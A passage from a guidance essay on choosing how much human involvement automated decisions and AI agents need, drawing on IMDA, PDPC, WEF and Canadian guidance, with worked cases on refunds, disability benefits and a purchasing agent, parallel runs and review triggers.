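IMDA adds factors for AI agents, whose risk depends on what they can access as well as on what they decide. An error has a greater impact if the agent works in a field where few mistakes are tolerable, or if it can see sensitive data, access outside systems, change records rather than only read them, or take irreversible actions. Errors are more likely if the agent plans its own steps, handles a complex task, interacts with other agents, or is exposed to untrusted data such as web pages. They are also more likely if the agent comes from an outside supplier and the organisation cannot fully inspect it.

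IMDA lists the agent's autonomy among the causes of risk, but that autonomy depends partly on the level of human involvement, which the board is trying to choose. To avoid circular reasoning, the board can rate the impact first, choose a provisional level, and then estimate how likely errors are at that level. If the remaining risk is too high, it can choose a level with more human involvement or reduce the agent's access. IMDA accepts that some risk always remains and leaves each organisation to decide how much it can tolerate.

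### A procedure for choosing the level

The following procedure, which no regulator prescribes, combines the published factors with a test of whether people can do the work required at each level.

1. List decisions, not systems.
2. Apply the legal minimum to each decision.
3. Rate its severity, reversibility, discretion, volume and speed.
4. Choose a candidate level.
5. Test whether people can do the job that this level gives them.
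6. Name the accountable owner.
7. Run the system in parallel with the existing process, without letting its decisions take effect.
8. Set triggers for moving to a fuller or more limited level.

A whole system is too large to be one entry on the list, because one program may make several decisions with very different consequences. A good entry is a single decision, such as "stop a disability benefit because the medical evidence no longer supports it", rather than "the benefits system". Continuing the same benefit needs a separate entry, because an error there harms different people in a different way.

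The ratings should cover harm to the people affected as well as the organisation's losses. For severity, the board should consider what a wrong decision would do to the person least able to bear it. For reversibility, it should ask how long a correction takes and what damage remains afterwards. Discretion is high if the rule contains words such as "reasonable", or if important facts are missing from the records. Volume and speed determine how much damage a fault can do before somebody notices.

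These ratings point to a candidate level. Where several rows below apply, the board should start with the highest one.

| What the ratings show | Candidate level |
|---|---|
| The decision needs judgement, or facts that are missing from the records, and an error does serious harm | Advised decision |
| An error does serious harm, but a person can check the proposal against documents | Case-by-case approval |
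| Serious errors occur mainly in cases that the software can reliably identify | Referral |
| Single errors are small and reversible, but a fault could cause large losses within hours | Supervision |
| Single errors are small and reversible, and losses build up slowly or stay within a fixed limit | After-the-fact review |

The board can also combine levels, such as referral with sample checks of the clear cases.

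The board then tests the candidate level on the people who will do the work. For approval, it plants errors and measures how many the reviewers catch. For supervision, it runs a drill to measure how quickly the duty manager stops the system. If people fail the test, the organisation can give them more time or better information, limit what the system may do, or not automate the decision. For a decision that does serious harm, it should not respond by choosing a level with less human responsibility, because a failed test does not make the software any safer.

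Senior leaders cannot examine every proposed use of AI when there are many. According to PDPC, the payments company Mastercard scores each proposed use and sends only high-risk ones to a council that includes its chief data, privacy and information security officers. Low-risk projects go straight to development. IMDA describes a similar arrangement at the drug company MSD, where agents with more autonomy go through a more demanding approval process. Sorting uses by risk saves executives' time, but a risky use that is scored too low could miss the scrutiny it needs, so someone outside the project teams should regularly check a sample of the uses rated low-risk.

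### Three worked cases

The procedure leads to different levels of human responsibility for a refund, a disability benefit and an AI agent that buys office supplies. The agent may spend up to £200 per order and £2,000 per month.

| | £20 refund | Stopping a disability benefit | Order of up to £200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal minimum | Usually none | In the EU, a person decides unless specific legislation allows automation | Usually none, because it is not a decision about an individual |
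| Severity | £20 | Loss of money for rent and care | £200 |
| Reversibility | One email | Arrears do not undo an eviction | Return or cancellation, perhaps for a fee |
| Discretion | Little | A great deal | Little, if the supplier is already approved |
| Volume and speed | Thousands a day, within seconds | 400 a day, and each can wait | A few a day, within seconds |
| Level | After-the-fact review, with a spending cap | Advised decision | After-the-fact review, with a monthly limit |

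The refund needs no reviewer, but the shop should check a monthly sample and let its complaints staff pay a customer without going through the software. A shop that pays 200 refunds a minute also needs supervision, because a fault could cost it tens of thousands of pounds within an hour. With the same invented error and catch rates, the referral threshold is about 2.4 per cent for a £900 television, compared with 22 per cent for the toaster, so a clerk should see many more of the television claims. A person should decide whether to close a customer's account for making false claims, because the records cannot show whether the customer lied.

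In the benefit case, the agency's five caseworkers receive 400 proposed stops a day. If a trial shows that a proper decision takes 24 minutes, the team can make only 100 decisions a day, so it fails the test at the current volume. The agency can increase the team to 20 caseworkers, or limit the software to 100 proposals a day and keep paying everybody else. The second option costs money in overpayments, but it prevents claimants from losing their benefit because a caseworker had only six minutes to decide. The software can continue benefits on its own where the law allows, with sample checks, since errors in those decisions mostly cost the agency money.

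The purchasing agent's monthly limit prevents it from wasting more than £2,000 before the next monthly check. A manager should approve any order above £200. The agent could split a £600 purchase into three orders of £200, even without intending to avoid that threshold, so the company also needs a daily limit for each supplier. An employee should phone the supplier to confirm any new bank details, because money sent to a fraudster is hard to recover. For a three-year contract, the agent should only gather offers and advise.

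Software outside the agent should enforce these limits. IMDA gives the example of Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company whose agent prepares the monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director authorises the employee records the agent may use, the contribution rates, the limits on expense claims and a ceiling on the total transfer. Secure hardware blocks anything outside these terms. The ceiling limits the total loss but does not ensure each employee gets the right amount, so someone still has to check individual payments.

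### Several levels in one application

One application can need several levels, as the purchasing agent shows. IMDA's framework gives the real example of Dayos, a company that replaced its internal IT request system with an AI agent. Dayos scored each type of request on the severity of an error, whether the action could be undone, and whether a person could realistically review it.

| Share of requests | Examples | Who acts |
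|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | The agent, once the user who made the request confirms its proposal; a reviewer checks a selection every two weeks |
| 30% | Corrections to links between systems | The agent proposes a solution, and an engineer approves it |
| 10% | Security changes, updates to live systems | People only |

Dayos says this saved $121,000 a year in licence costs, but IMDA gives no error rates. The company treats the actions in the first row as fully reversible, which is also open to question. It can withdraw access that the agent granted by mistake, but someone may already have read confidential files. The user's confirmation doesn't protect against this if the user is an impostor. Another company could reasonably send access requests for sensitive files to an engineer.

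Two careful boards can also disagree when they have the same figures. Suppose legislation allows the benefit agency to stop payments automatically in clear cases. In the earlier referral example, reviewing every file would have prevented 20 more wrongful stops for £240,000. One board may pay for the reviews because any of the 20 claimants could lose her home. Another may spend the money on obtaining missing medical evidence, hoping to prevent more than 20 errors. The boards disagree about how much harm a wrongful stop does and how well the alternative would work, and they can't settle either question with a matrix. Each board should record its reasons and the number of errors it expects, so that it can later check whether it was right.

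### Running the system in parallel

Before the system's decisions take effect, the organisation can run it on real cases while staff continue to decide them without seeing its answers. Someone who does not know which answers came from the system then settles the disagreements between it and the staff.

Suppose the benefit software and the caseworkers each decide the same 2,000 cases and disagree on 90. The software turns out to be wrong in 40 of these and the caseworkers in 50. They may also have made the same mistakes in cases where they agreed, so the agency checks 300 of those 1,910 cases and finds three errors, which suggests about 19 shared errors in total. On that estimate, the software was wrong in about 59 cases, or 3 per cent, and the caseworkers in about 69, or 3.5 per cent. The agency can't be sure of either rate, because the true number of shared errors could plausibly be from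 about four to 55. It should also compare the errors between groups of claimants.

At 400 cases a day, the agency would have its 2,000 cases after a week. It should run the trial longer, because a single week may not include the end of a month, a holiday or a new form. The company can run a similar trial of a purchasing agent by having it prepare orders without sending them, then comparing those orders with what its staff bought.

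A parallel run does not test how people will use the software, since they never see its answers. If the board has chosen advised decisions or approval, it therefore needs a separate test with planted errors. A parallel run also does not show whether customers will change their behaviour once they learn what the software accepts. IMDA recommends introducing agents gradually and monitoring them afterwards, which makes sense for other automated decisions too. For example, the agency could start with 5% of its cases and increase the share only if the results match those of the trial.

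The World Economic Forum also recommends running a second model, trained on newer data, alongside the main one after launch. The second model processes the same cases without affecting anybody. If it consistently does better, the patterns in the data have probably changed, and the organisation should review its data and consider replacing the main model.

### When to change the level

The board should decide in advance what would make it change the level, because a manager who is under pressure can usually find a reason to wait. Triggers for the benefit agency might look like this:

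| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| A change to the rule, model or data source | Repeat the parallel run before the change takes effect |
| Seven or more errors in a monthly sample of 300 decisions | Move to a fuller level or stop the system until staff find the cause |
| A catch rate below the point where review pays for itself | Improve the reviewers' working conditions, and limit the system until they pass a new test |
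| Cases with categories or values that the software has not met before | Send these cases to a person |
| More referrals than staff can handle for two weeks | Add staff or slow the system down |
| Six months of low error rates, and reviewers whose changes do not improve the results | Consider a more limited level |

A trigger based on error counts has to allow for chance. Suppose the trigger is seven errors in a monthly sample of 300. If the true error rate is 1 per cent, the sample will reach seven errors only about once in two and a half years. If the rate rises to 3 per cent, it will do so in about four months out of five. A trigger of four errors would detect the rise sooner, but it would also go off in about one month in three even if the rate were still 1 per cent.

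The owner should be able to move to a fuller level at once, on her own authority. Moving to a more limited level should take longer and need the board's approval, because claimants bear the consequences if the board is wrong. But a fuller level may not be safer if the agency suddenly sends every file to five caseworkers, because they will have to rush. Stopping the system may then protect claimants better.

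Regular reviews can catch gradual changes that don't set off a trigger. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat requires departments to review their assessments on a schedule and whenever a system's functions or scope change. It suggests more frequent reviews for systems that are at level III or IV, have high volumes or many clients, or operate in a fast-changing environment. The World Economic Forum likewise suggests reviewing systems more often when the patterns they detect change quickly. Software that recognises cats needs less frequent review than software that detects fraudulent emails, because fraudsters keep changing their methods.

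Complaints and overrides can also show that a level no longer fits. In its *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the Government of Canada proposed that departments record complaints, unexpected effects and human overrides, and use them to correct problems. IMDA recommends monitoring how often reviewers override an agent and how long they take. Neither figure is conclusive on its own, so before acting on a change in either, the owner should plant some errors and check whether reviewers catch them.

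### What distorts the choice

There is little good evidence of how organisations choose a level in practice. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, guidance from the British data protection regulator, cites a survey of 1,000 UK human resources and recruitment professionals, 37 per cent of whom said they automated rejections entirely. The survey comes from Zinc, which sells background checks to employers and so has a commercial interest in the subject. The figure is a share of respondents, so it does not mean that software alone rejects 37 per cent of applicants. Some respondents may also have meant simple rules, such as rejecting anyone without a work permit. Still, the survey suggests that many employers use a very limited level of human responsibility for a decision that can greatly affect the applicant.

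Cost targets can lead an organisation to choose a level with too little human involvement. The World Economic Forum lists operating costs and customers' experience among the factors to consider, and both are legitimate reasons to leave people out of refund decisions. But suppose the benefit agency's finance director has promised to save £300,000 by ending 10,000 reviews. Whoever then rates the severity of wrongly stopping someone's benefit knows that the savings depend on a low rating. The board should therefore complete the ratings before anyone calculates the savings, and someone who is not responsible for the budget should check the ratings.

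Fear of blame often pushes leaders the other way, towards having someone review every case. An executive who worries about headlines may want a caseworker's name on each file, even if the caseworker has no time to read it and becomes a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for the system's errors. A board can resist this by requiring the same evidence for adding a reviewer as for removing one, including a measurement of how many errors reviewers catch and what it costs to catch them.

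Often the level was right when it was chosen and became wrong as circumstances changed. If the agency's daily proposals rise from 400 to 600, five caseworkers have four minutes for each file instead of six, even though no one has decided that four minutes is enough. A software update can also change which level is right, because review that was worthwhile at a 2 per cent error rate may not be at 1 per cent. An expiry date on every approval would make the organisation reconsider the level. The owner would have to renew the approval each year with current figures for errors, caseload and catch rates. If she did not, the system would have to stop or return to a fuller level.
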